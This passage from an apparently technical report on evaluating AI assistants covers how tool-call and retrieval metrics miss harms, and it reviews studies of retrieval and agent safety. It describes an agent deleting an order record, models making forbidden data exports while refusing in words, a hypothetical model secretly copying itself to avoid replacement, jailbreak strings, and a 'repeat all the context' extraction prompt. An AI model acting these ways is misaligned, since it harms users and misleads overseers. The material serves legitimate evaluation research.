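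| Metric and setting | Result for refund plus deletion |
|---|---|
| DeepEval tool correctness, default | 0.5, passes |
| DeepEval tool correctness, exact match | Fails |
| Ragas tool call accuracy, strict order | 0 |
| Ragas tool call F1 | 0.67 |
| Microsoft task navigation efficiency, exact match | Fails |
| Microsoft task navigation efficiency, in-order or any-order match | Passes |
| LangChain strict, unordered or subset match | Fails |
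| LangChain superset match | Passes |
| ADK tool trajectory, exact match (default) | Fails |
| ADK tool trajectory, in-order or any-order match | Passes |
| Google Cloud, default | Fails |

The looser settings pass the run because they only check that the expected calls are present. Older versions of the fractional metrics had the same weakness because of their denominator. An earlier DeepEval page for multimodal tool correctness divides by the number of expected tools, so this run would score 1/1. Ragas' tool call accuracy once worked the same way. In *Incorrect calculation at ToolCallAccuracy*, the GitHub user licux (2025) reported that an unexpected call left the score at 1 and argued that it should be lower. A collaborator on the project replied that the score was 1.0/1 because the agent had made the one call in the reference. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists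 a metric with the same name and denominator. Ragas now multiplies the accuracy of the arguments by 1 if the sequence of calls matches and by 0 if it doesn't.

In general, suppose an agent correctly makes all $k$ expected calls and also makes $n$ unexpected ones. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{k}{k} = 1, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{k}{k+n}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2k}{2k+n}.$$

Dividing by the expected calls gives recall, which no number of extra calls can lower. Dividing by the calls made gives precision, which is DeepEval's current choice. Ragas' F1 score combines the two. (For two expected calls and one extra, the formula gives 0.80, although Ragas' worked example prints 0.67.)

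Precision does fall when the agent deletes the record, but it falls less when the agent also makes more expected calls. If the expected list also includes looking up the order and reading the policy, the run with the deletion scores 3/4 and passes even a threshold of 0.7. With nine expected calls, the score is 0.9, so an agent on a long task can delete a record and barely lower its score.

Exact matching fails the run with the deletion, but it also fails an agent that reads the returns policy twice, because it doesn't distinguish harmful extra calls from harmless ones. A team whose build keeps failing over harmless lookups has a good reason to choose a looser setting, and all of Microsoft's and ADK's looser settings allow extra calls. LangChain's subset mode fits better here, because it accepts any calls on the reference list and rejects all others. The developer can therefore list the harmless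 lookups without requiring them.

Metrics that use a judge might flag the deletion. Microsoft's tool selection evaluator checks for unnecessary tools. If the developer supplies the list of available tools, DeepEval's tool correctness metric also uses a judge to score whether the choice of tools was the best one, then takes the lower of the two scores. A judge's score below 0.5 would fail the run.

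Task completion, the main metric DeepEval recommends for agents, would probably pass a run in which the user asks for a refund and the agent both refunds the order and deletes it, because the trace shows the refund. A judge who saw `delete_order` in the trace could mark the run down, but the metric's definition gives no reason to. Ragas' goal accuracy compares the result with a reference such as "order 1182 refunded", which the conversation matches. Microsoft's tool call success evaluator checks for technical errors, and the deletion ran without any. ADK also counts the tool calls in every run and would report two here, but this count is informational and can't fail a test.

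### Refund decisions that differ between groups

The shop guarantees refunds for 30 days and lets the assistant decide on later requests until day 45. The assistant grants 60% of these later requests when they are written in standard English and 40% when they are written in a regional dialect, though the facts of the purchases are the same.

No single run breaks a rule, because the policy permits both answers. If the assistant says that late refunds are discretionary and then grants or declines one, its reply is faithful to the policy, relevant and in role. If the expected list contains only the order lookup, a refusal scores 1/1 on tool correctness and a grant scores 1/2, so both pass at the default threshold. Task completion also passes if the developer defines the task as deciding the request under the policy. If the judge has to infer the task, it may infer that the task was to get a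 refund and fail the refusals. The pass rate would then fall to about half, but the developer would still have to split the results by group to see who was refused.

To find the difference, the team can write 200 late requests in standard English and rewrite each in the dialect, keeping the product, the price, the number of days and the customer's history the same. For pair $i$, let $x_i$ be 1 if the assistant refunds the standard version and 0 if it refuses, and let $y_i$ be the same for the dialect version. The quantity of interest is the average difference,

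$$D = \frac{1}{200}\sum_{i=1}^{200}(x_i - y_i).$$

Suppose the decisions come out like this:

| | Dialect version refunded | Dialect version refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version refunded | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Standard version refused | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

Then $D = (60-20)/200 = 0.2$, a gap of 20 percentage points. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, sets aside the 120 pairs in which both versions got the same decision. In the other 80, the standard version won 60 times and the dialect version 20 times. If dialect made no difference, each would win about 40. The test statistic is

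$$\chi^2 = \frac{(60-20)^2}{60+20} = 20,$$

and the exact form of the test puts the probability of a split at least this uneven at about 9 in a million. A 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly 12 to 28 points.

The two refund rates don't determine the whole table, so the same rates could come with weaker evidence. The evidence would be weakest if the two versions got opposite decisions in every pair, with 120 pairs favoring standard English and 80 favoring dialect. The statistic would then fall to 8, which still corresponds to a probability of about 0.005. Sample size matters more. With 20 pairs in the original table's proportions, the split would be 6 to 2, and a fair assistant would produce a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time.

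Random variation in the assistant's decisions also tends to average out across the pairs, because it is as likely to favor one version as the other. The 200 requests should differ from one another, since running one request 200 times would give a precise answer about that request only.

Matching the pairs is the hard part. If the dialect versions are also vaguer or ruder, the test may be measuring vagueness or rudeness, so someone who speaks the dialect should check them. A gap would show that the assistant responds to how a request is written, but not how actual customers in that group fare, since their requests may differ in other ways. The team also has to decide in advance how large a gap it will accept, because with 20,000 pairs even a one-point difference could be statistically significant.

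### Where each harm becomes visible

The table sorts harms by how much of the system's behavior a tester has to examine.

| Where the harm shows | Example | Which of the six metrics read it |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | Another customer's address | Faithfulness and answer relevancy |
| One conversation | Growing agreement with a customer's suspicions about a courier | Role adherence and knowledge retention |
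| The final state | A deleted order record | None directly, though task completion and tool correctness read traces of the agent's actions |
| Many runs | Unequal refund rates | None |

A metric can be applied at the right level and still not measure the harm. Knowledge retention, for example, can miss harm that builds up over a conversation. When Jev does the scoring, one question is whether any assistant turn "forgets or contradicts a fact the user stated". Suppose a customer insists that the courier is following him. An assistant that keeps agreeing doesn't contradict him, while one that gently disagrees could lose points if Jev treats the suspicion as a fact. In the default mode, the judge looks only for failures to recall, so it shouldn't penalize disagreement, but it doesn't penalize agreement either. Role adherence might not catch the harm either, since agreeing with an upset customer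 can look like the friendly manner the role calls for.

The final state needs its own row because a complete record of tool calls can still fail to show the damage. Suppose the agent makes only the expected call, but the refund tool's own code deletes the order when the refund covers the full price. The run scores 1/1 on tool correctness and passes exact matching, and only the database would show that the order is gone. Ragas describes goal accuracy as comparing the workflow's end state with a reference, but the metric's inputs are the messages and the reference text, so its information about the end state comes from the conversation.

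DeepEval's trajectory metrics, like AWS's evaluators, each score the trace of a single task, so they don't compare one run with another. Averaging the scores doesn't add that comparison, because 400 passing scores average to a passing score.

### What a custom metric requires

A custom test could detect each of these harms. For the deleted record, a short program could copy the database before and after the run, compare the copies, and fail the run if anything other than the refund changed.

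That check is a strong argument for custom metrics, because the developer only needs to know what a refund should change and doesn't have to foresee the deletion. The check would also catch a closed account, a second refund or an edited address. It works because the shop can specify the correct final state in full, which is realistic for a refund but much less so for an open-ended request such as tidying up a customer's account.

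Other checks require the developer to anticipate more. Apple's *ToolCallEvaluator* can test for disallowed tools, but somebody has to decide which ones to disallow. ADK lets developers write yes-or-no rules, called rubrics, for a judge to apply. One example is that the agent shouldn't call the pricing tool when the user asked only about availability. A developer can write that rule only after thinking of the unwanted call. To catch the leaked address, the developer has to know that the policy documents might contain personal details, and the metric needs the customer's identity and a record of whose address is whose.

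A custom metric can also miss harm done through tool calls if its prompt includes only the reply, as the Ragas harmfulness prompt does. DeepEval's sample custom metric compares the reply with an expected reply, so a team that copied the sample and changed only the criteria would still leave out the tool calls.

A run can fail a rubric about harm and still pass overall, because ADK averages the verdicts on a run's rubrics. Its sample configuration for final replies sets the threshold at 0.8. A team that used that threshold with five rubrics, four on tone and helpfulness and one on privacy, would pass a reply that broke only the privacy rule, since 4/5 is 0.8. Putting the privacy rule in its own criterion with a threshold of 1.0 would make that reply fail.

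For unequal refunds, a developer could write an ordinary custom metric that runs both versions of a request in one test case and fails the pair if the decisions differ. With the numbers above, this metric would fail 80 of the 200 pairs, including the 20 in which the dialect version did better. It would also fail pairs from a fair assistant whose discretionary decisions vary at random. The team needs to set its limit on $D$ for the whole set of pairs instead.

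## Experiments on retrieval systems: does adding documents change what a model will say?

The leaked address and the deleted order record above were invented examples, but researchers have measured what real models do when a retrieval system gives them documents. Their results bear on the common shortcut of testing a finished retrieval system only for accuracy, which is roughly what most of the recommended sets test. A team may take this shortcut because it assumes that the model's maker has already tested the model for safety, and that adding documents the company chose can only make the answers safer.

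### Eleven models with and without documents

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions across 16 categories of risk, including malware, fraud, adult content and misinformation. They assumed that a model should answer none of the questions. Each model first answered from its own knowledge. It then answered again with instructions to use only five passages, which a standard keyword search had picked from about 20 million in English Wikipedia. Letting the models use their own knowledge as well made almost no difference. Llama Guard 2, Meta's model for classifying text as safe or unsafe, judged the answers.

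The table shows the percentage of answers that were unsafe. The last column is the average of the two before it, weighted by how often the search returned safe passages (94.7% of questions) and unsafe ones (5.3%).

| Model | No documents | Safe passages | Unsafe passages | With documents, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 7.8 | 26.1 | 8.8 |
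| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 | 9.2 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5 | 2.7 | 11.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 | 2.9 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5 | 11.7 | 49.2 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 | 12.8 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7 | 19.9 | 60.3 | 22.0 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 | 37.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 | 38.8 |

Eight of the eleven models became markedly less safe. Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers rose from about 17 to more than 500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers stayed near 1%, and Zephyr, a version of Mistral without the safety training, was about as unsafe as before. All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates shouldn't be read as estimates for current models.

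In the first three rows, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B had the same unsafe rate without documents, but with documents the two Llama models' rates were about nine times Claude's. An and colleagues conclude that the safest model without retrieval will probably also be the safest with it. That holds as a rough ranking, but a team that tested only the bare models couldn't have used the scores to choose among these three.

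Adding documents also changed the kinds of harm. Without documents, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in seven of the 16 categories, most often malware, tailored financial advice and the unauthorized practice of law. With documents, it gave unsafe answers in all 16, including new categories such as misinformation, adult content and political campaigning. The pattern varied between models even though they all received the same passages.

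The exact rates depend on the judge, Llama Guard 2, which agreed with another safety judge on 85% of answers. It often wrongly flagged Wikipedia passages as unsafe, so it may have flagged some answers that only summarized a passage, which would inflate the rates measured with documents. The rates also depend on which categories count as unsafe, since a legal research product is supposed to answer legal questions. Even so, the published examples include a guide to escaping the police and a speech that misleads voters about climate change, both of which the model had refused to write without documents.

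### How safe documents can lead to an unsafe answer

Unsafe passages made unsafe answers much more likely, but they were too rare to explain the increase in unsafe answers. About 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came after the search had returned only safe passages. If the remaining questions had also retrieved only safe passages and drawn unsafe answers at the same rate as the others, the model's overall unsafe rate would have fallen only from 9.2% to 7.9%.

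For the guide to escaping the police, the search returned a history of car chases, a passage on Second World War fighter planes, some legal commentary and an article about a fugitive. None of them explained how to escape. Llama-3-8B wrote the guide anyway, mostly from its own knowledge, and turned a remark about police using GPS trackers into a suggestion that the driver use them.

An and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches models to refuse direct requests but doesn't prepare them for summarizing sources. Once a model starts summarizing, it may try to be helpful by adding whatever it knows. This is a conjecture, since they didn't examine the models' internal workings. They did find that a single passage could change a model's behavior and that more passages generally made it less safe.

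A model can also look safe because it is bad at using documents. On 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the passages, Gemma-7B answered only 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, while every other model got at least 63% right and refused fewer than 5%. Gemma's low unsafe rate in the table therefore partly reflects its failure to answer from the documents. A team that saw only the safety score might choose Gemma without knowing about this weakness, although a retrieval test suite would probably reveal it.

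The researchers also tested two automated red-teaming methods, GCG and AutoDAN, which search for a string of text that makes a model comply when it is added to a harmful question. Both methods found strings that worked well on Llama-3-8B without documents, but most of those strings failed once the model had documents. Strings developed with the documents in place worked better, so these failures don't show that retrieval protects against attack. Even those strings became somewhat less effective in use, because adding them to the question changed which passages the search returned. A team that reuses attacks designed for a model without documents could therefore get a reassuring result from a system that is less safe when people ask it harmful questions without any attack string. The experiment was small, with 50 questions for each of two models, and it assumed an attacker with full access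 to the model.

### What happens when researchers control the documents

In the 2025 experiment, the search engine decided which passages each model received. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, removed the search engine and supplied the documents directly. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles could answer, and put 346 of them to five open models under four conditions:

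- no documents
- a document that contains the answer
- documents on the same topic that don't contain the answer
- unrelated documents, on subjects such as birds or gardening

Three safety models judged each response, which counted as unsafe if at least two flagged it. All five models gave unsafe responses most often when a document contained the answer. This supports the earlier warning that safety test results for a model alone don't hold for a retrieval system.

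The results for harmless documents on the same topic were more mixed. Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave unsafe responses about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Phi's rate rose slightly but stayed very low. Only Qwen clearly showed the 2025 pattern. When asked about dispersing a chemical agent, Qwen wrote that the documents lacked the details, then listed steps anyway.

The researchers separately measured how often each model gave the specific information the question asked for. These percentages, shown in the table, are higher than the rates of unsafe responses, partly because some accurate answers concerned historical events and partly because some included a disclaimer that satisfied the judges.

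| Model | No documents | Answer in document | Same topic | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

The two studies' results may differ because the questions were different. The 2025 questions included requests for guides and speeches, which a model can write from general knowledge. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out requests to generate harmful content and asked mainly for particular facts, which a model can't supply if it doesn't know them. The models were also different, and five models are too few to show how common Qwen's behavior is.

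Among the five models tested, those that did better on harmless questions tended to reveal less harmful information (a correlation of -0.70). The researchers had expected the models best at using documents to be the most dangerous, as Gemma-7B's case suggested. With so few models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in five, so this is weak evidence that capable models are safer, but it does count against the idea that good retrieval skills must make a model dangerous.

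Every model responded most safely when given unrelated documents. So neither extra text nor the instruction to answer from documents, which was the same in all three document conditions, is enough on its own to cause the problem. But in many of the refusals, the only reason given was that the documents lacked the information. A team testing a shop's AI assistant could ask about explosives, get a refusal because the returns policy doesn't mention them, and conclude that the model has good safety training. The refusals might stop when the shop adds safety sheets for garden chemicals to the assistant's documents.

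This also suggests that the risk is greatest for products whose documents include material related to dangerous questions. In the 2025 experiment, a search of all of Wikipedia could nearly always find something related to the question. A medical or security database contains much more material relevant to a question about weapons than a store of shipping policies does.

The choice of judge affected which harms were detected. One of the three judges, Google's ShieldGemma, flagged 0.2% of responses about fraud and scams, while the other two flagged 14.8% and 16.2%. ShieldGemma's four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material, none of which fits fraud well. A team that used it alone would have a content-safety metric that detected almost no fraud.

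*RAG-Safety-Bench* is in English and uses only Wikipedia. Because the researchers supplied the documents, the benchmark doesn't measure how often a real search engine would find a harmful one. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the researchers left out commercial models because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. They also ran each test only once.

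Evidence from web pages is closer to the 2025 result. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real pages, which ranged from discouraging the behavior to explaining how to do it. Even pages that opposed the behavior or warned about it raised harmful compliance by an average of 25% compared with no page. The effect was strongest for pages closely related to the request. Four of the eight models, like the outlier in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, came from the Qwen2.5 family, so the average may overstate the effect for other families. However, Nawal and colleagues report similar patterns in several closed frontier models.

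### Filters around the model

Real products often add other protections, such as filters on questions and answers and standing instructions to refuse harmful requests. The two Wikipedia studies tested models without such filters. The 2025 study used a filter model to judge the answers, so a product that ran the same filter with the same settings on its answers would have blocked every answer the study counted as unsafe. It would still have let through any unsafe answers the filter missed, which the study couldn't count.

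Some researchers have added protections to their test systems, with modest results. Nawal and colleagues tried Llama Guard on inputs and outputs, summaries in place of full pages, shorter excerpts, and a defense that considers the question and the page together. Harmful compliance remained elevated under each. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports that refusal rates fell on all four of its benchmarks once models could retrieve information. Safety instructions raised refusal rates moderately, but in most cases not to the level of models without retrieval.

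The experiments tested researchers' versions of the protections, not any company's own filters on its live product. The rates also apply only to harmful questions, which hardly any of a shop's customers would ask, so Llama-3-8B's 9.2% isn't an estimate of the share of customers who would get an unsafe answer.

Documents might also affect the filter. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested this by giving a filter the same question and answer with and without five retrieved documents attached to the question, and checking whether its verdict changed. A product team could copy this test. If the verdict often changes, the team needs to retest a filter that performed well on a chatbot before using it on a retrieval system.

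### Leaks from the document store and from training data

Retrieval systems can expose private text from two sources, the document store and the text the model memorized in training. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, found that adding retrieval exposed text in the store but helped protect memorized text. To attack the store, they combined a search phrase with a command such as "Please repeat all the context". With GPT-3.5-turbo and a store of medical conversations, 183 of 250 prompts that asked about particular diseases made the model copy text from the store. To test memorization, they used GPT-Neo-1.3B, whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. Their prompts extracted 245 email addresses from the model on its own but only two when it also received Wikipedia passages.

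The models in that study are now very old, but newer attacks on document stores still work. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) reports an extraction rate of 24.6% from a store of medical conversations, even with a similarity cutoff that let the system return only documents very close to the query. The cutoff also removed about half of the relevant documents, so it would have made the product considerably worse without stopping the leak. *ALDEN* (2026) describes an attack that outperformed earlier ones, though on a standard system with no built-in defenses or content filters. A well-defended product may leak less, just as it may give fewer unsafe answers.

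Personal details can be exposed without an attacker. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems, describes staff putting personal details into documents without realizing that the system will later index them, much like the note about Ms. Lind's shoes. Most proposed protections for the document store remove or disguise personal details. The reviewers found much less work on keeping documents from employees who aren't authorized to see them, and few protections that account for what a particular user is allowed to know. They rated access control as highly relevant but immature.

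The finding that retrieval reduces leaks of training data has also needed revision. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, repeated the Enron test over ten-turn conversations, using three models with 6 to 12 billion parameters. Retrieval still reduced leaks of contact details by 74% to 83% when the system discarded earlier turns, but by only 26% to 38% when it kept the whole conversation, as chatbots commonly do. With retrieval on, keeping the whole conversation led to 3.6 to 4.9 times as many leaks as discarding earlier turns, and keeping just one previous turn led to about as many leaks as keeping them all.

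Irrelevant documents provided much of the protection. When the system did not retain earlier turns, random Wikipedia passages gave at least 91% of the benefit. The models had no chat training, which limits how far the figures apply to commercial assistants, but the effect of conversation history still matters for product categories. A retrieval suite limited to single questions would miss most of these leaks, and the usual chatbot metrics cover whole conversations but don't measure leaks.

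Khaderi and colleagues also measured how many false alarms a leak metric based only on the replies would produce. In their main experiment, 29% to 53% of the contact details that matched the Enron data were already in the text given to the model, mostly because the attacker had supplied them.

### What faithfulness and relevancy would record

The unsafe answers and the leaks fall into a few types, which a standard retrieval suite would score differently. The table shows the likely scores under the definitions given earlier.

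| Reply | Faithfulness (DeepEval) | Faithfulness (Ragas) | Answer relevancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions taken from a document | High | High | High |
| Dangerous instructions from the model's own knowledge | High unless they contradict a document | Low | High |
| Medical record repeated because the user asked for the context | High | High | High |
| Requested phone number recalled from training data | High unless it contradicts a document | Low | High |
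| Refusal of a harmful question | Few claims to check | Few claims to check | Probably low |

Harm that comes straight from the documents gets the best scores. Ms. Lind's address at least lowered answer relevancy, but the medical record wouldn't, because the user asked for it. Ragas' stricter definition would help catch material the model adds itself, and would probably have failed most of the police guide. But the team would see only a low faithfulness score, which normally means the model has made something up. The team might then add a document that covers the missing points, and the same dangerous answer would pass.

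A safer model can score lower on relevancy, because a refusal doesn't answer the question. If a team added harmful questions to its suite and kept only the usual metrics, the model that refused them all could get the lowest relevancy score.

Most teams would miss even that, because ordinary retrieval tests don't trigger the harm. A team that tests the model alone with harmful questions and the retrieval system with harmless ones would still miss it, because neither test combines a harmful question with relevant documents.

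A fairly small test could show that adding documents makes a model's answers less safe. Suppose a team had put 100 questions like those in the 2025 study to Llama-3-8B. Without documents, the team would have had about a 74% chance of seeing no unsafe answers. With documents, it should have expected about nine. To detect a similar problem in its own product, a team would have to run the questions through the whole system, with its filters on and relevant documents in the store.

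## Experiments on agents: chat-safety scores and harms the transcript does not show

An agent, like a retrieval system, may be less safe than the bare model's test score suggests, because the scaffold changes how the model receives a task and lets it act on other systems. The agent's harms can also be harder to grade, because they may not appear in its messages.

### Safety scores with and without a scaffold

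The largest experiment on scaffolds found that two common ones made almost no difference on average. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put 2,617 test items to six models that were leading systems in February 2026. The models answered in four ways:

- directly, with no scaffold
- in a reasoning loop called ReAct, with a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the question text
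- with a critic, a second copy of the model that reviewed the answer for bias, sycophancy and other faults
- by map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into parts, separate calls ("workers") answer the parts, and a last call combines their answers

The items tested social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). Across 60,112 scored evaluations, the share of safe answers was 75.9% with direct use, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Both differences from direct use are within the 2-percentage-point margin Gringras set in advance. Map-reduce lowered the share by 7.3 points to 68.6%, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

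Part of that fall comes from how map-reduce handles multiple-choice questions, which made up three of the four tests. When the model split a question into parts, it usually left out the answer options. Gringras logged the text passing between calls in 150 map-reduce runs. Options appeared in 75 of the original questions but in only 8 of the 423 inputs sent to workers. The workers answered fragments of the question in their own words, without the options, and the last call then had to use those answers to choose an option.

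To test this explanation, Gringras gave the options back to the workers on 200 items. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 with map-reduce, and 186 with map-reduce and the options restored. The same change recovered between 40% and 66% of the loss for three other models, but none of it for Llama 4 Maverick. Restoring the options also changed the workers' instructions, so the recovered share doesn't measure the effect of the missing options alone. A small test of a commercial framework is also consistent with this explanation. In LangChain's version of map-reduce, workers also see the original question, and DeepSeek's bias score fell by 4 points, compared with 28 points in Gringras's version on the same 50 items.

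The missing options reflect a real problem, because a map-reduce product can also lose context when it splits a request. But a developer who saw only the lower score might conclude that the scaffold had made the model more biased or less truthful, when the scaffold had partly changed the question.

Some models also changed far more than the average did. In the sycophancy items, a user describes their background and opinions, then asks a question to which one answer would please them. Map-reduce raised the average share of non-sycophantic answers only from 33.8% to 34.2%, but it lowered Opus's share from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%.

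One possible reason is that the models split the questions into sub-questions differently. About half of Opus's sets of sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions, compared with about a quarter of Llama 4's, and the final answers were more sycophantic when this happened. Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, so it is a hypothesis rather than an established explanation. Whatever the cause, the average would have misled anyone deploying either model.

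The over-refusal test had a similar problem. Its average score rose by 8.4 points under map-reduce because models refused fewer harmless requests, which made up three quarters of the items. But on the unsafe requests that made up the rest, Llama 4's refusal rate fell from 94.4% to 83.2%, a decline the average score did not show.

These results count against the simple claim that agents are less safe than the models inside them. Two scaffolds had almost no average effect, and the third's effect came partly from how the test worked. However, the experiment measured bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and over-refusal, and no item let a model delete a record or send money to the wrong person. Even the ReAct setup was only loosely an agent, because its tools couldn't affect anything outside the test and the model called a tool in only about a quarter of the logged runs.

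### Why a good answer might not predict a good action

In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that testers can't establish how an agent will behave in use by describing a situation to a model and asking what it would do.

In one of their examples, a questionnaire tells a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it will. An agent in that position would see lunch plans, a fire-safety policy, a cheerful email about the new version and a folder of deployment files, and nobody would point out that it had a choice to make. The agent could also do far more than answer yes or no, would see the result of each step before taking the next, and might have a memory and a planning routine that the bare model lacked.

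The argument therefore rests on differences in the inputs, the outputs, the continuing interaction and the internal processing. Gringras mainly varied the processing. The models still received a test question and returned an answer, so the small average effects of ReAct and the critic are compatible with the argument. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also describe their evidence as preliminary and the question as open. A difference between two settings is a reason to test both, but a developer can't infer from it whether the agent will behave worse, better or about the same.

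### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

Other researchers have given models the same harmful request in chat and again with tools available. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, broke the change from chat to action into steps. They tested eight open-weight models on requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused.

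| Model | Chat | Chat, with an agent's instructions | Tools visible, told to reply in words | Tools visible, told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 78.0 |
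| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 79.4 |

Telling a model that it was an agent had little consistent effect, which fits Gringras's small averages. Refusals fell when the model could see the tools, even though it was told to reply in words, and fell further when it was told to act. Chat scores also poorly predicted which models would do worst. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B both refused about 94% of requests in chat, but when told to act, Llama refused 9.6% and Gemma 67.3%.

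The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the scoring changed along with the setting. An LLM judge scored the two chat columns, while the researchers scored the other two by looking for the relevant tool calls. They turned off the models' extended reasoning where they could, so the results may not hold for agents that reason at length before acting.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) followed individual requests instead of comparing overall rates. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and two versions with tools, one of which added pressure to comply. They used fixed rules to check each tool call for problems such as missing authorization or requests for protected data. The percentages below come from the version with tools but without the added pressure.

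| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, among requests refused in chat | Unsafe call, among all harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3 | 51.9 | 54.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5 | 28.7 | 35.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0 | 22.9 | 28.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3 | 13.2 | 17.2 |
| Command R 7B | 66.7 | 9.8 | 11.2 |

The middle column matters most for someone relying on a chat test. When Qwen refused a request in chat, it made an unsafe tool call on the matching request about half the time. Command R did so about one time in ten.

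Gemma failed to refuse 36.7% of the harmful requests in chat but made unsafe calls on only 17.2% of them with tools, and Mistral and Command R show the same pattern. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because a model can fail to refuse without giving harmful help. Still, they suggest that tools can change which requests go wrong without making more of them go wrong, so the last column is less alarming than it may look.

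Gupta and colleagues named the tools to use in their requests with tools but not in the chat versions, so the models may just have been following a more specific instruction. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, had already tested this on six commercial and open models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of their requests named a tool and others gave only the goal. For five of the six models, the wording did not significantly change how often they made forbidden calls.

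Cartagena and Teixeira also compared what a model said with what it did in the same run. In some runs, each of the six models told the user that it had to protect private data and also called the tool that retrieved or exported that data. Even with instructions to check that each action was authorized, this happened in 219 runs, about 5% of the runs in that condition. With instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused in words.

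The researchers scored the refusal in the last message, after the tool calls had ended, so some models may have refused only after opening the records and realizing what they contained. That would be a more innocent failure, but the agent would still have retrieved the records. A content-safety metric that scores the reply is a blind metric, in the sense used earlier, because it would pass all of these runs for ending in a polite refusal.

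Differences between the models are harder to interpret. Under neutral instructions, Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the others. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of this gap to Claude's avoidance of tools, because among runs with at least one tool call, every model stayed within the rules only 11% to 24% of the time. But making no call is also what a safe agent should do with a forbidden request, so looking only at runs with a call leaves out many of the cases in which the model behaved well. An assistant that never issues refunds would pass any test for wrongful refunds, so to tell caution from inactivity, a team also has to run legitimate requests and check that the agent completes them.

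Two other experiments found effects of very different sizes. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), models that handle images as well as text were more likely to fail to refuse harmful requests when they had tools. This happened on every dataset, but the average increase was only 5.7 points. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared research agents with their base models. In one comparison, DrugAgent's accuracy on science questions was 34 points lower than its base model's, while the success rate of harmful requests was 70 points higher. The same paper warns against treating a low refusal rate as a count of successful harms, since an agent can fail to refuse a request and also fail to carry it out.

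The experiments on harmful requests support the claim that refusal in chat is a poor guide to what the same model does with tools, but not the broader claim that agents are less safe. The size of the difference depends on the model and its instructions. In Cartagena and Teixeira's test, safety instructions raised GPT-5.2's share of runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73%, so a developer would need to test the agent with the instructions it will actually have. These experiments start with a user who asks for something harmful, so they provide little evidence about mistakes such as cancelling the wrong order after an honest request.

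### Discrimination in decisions

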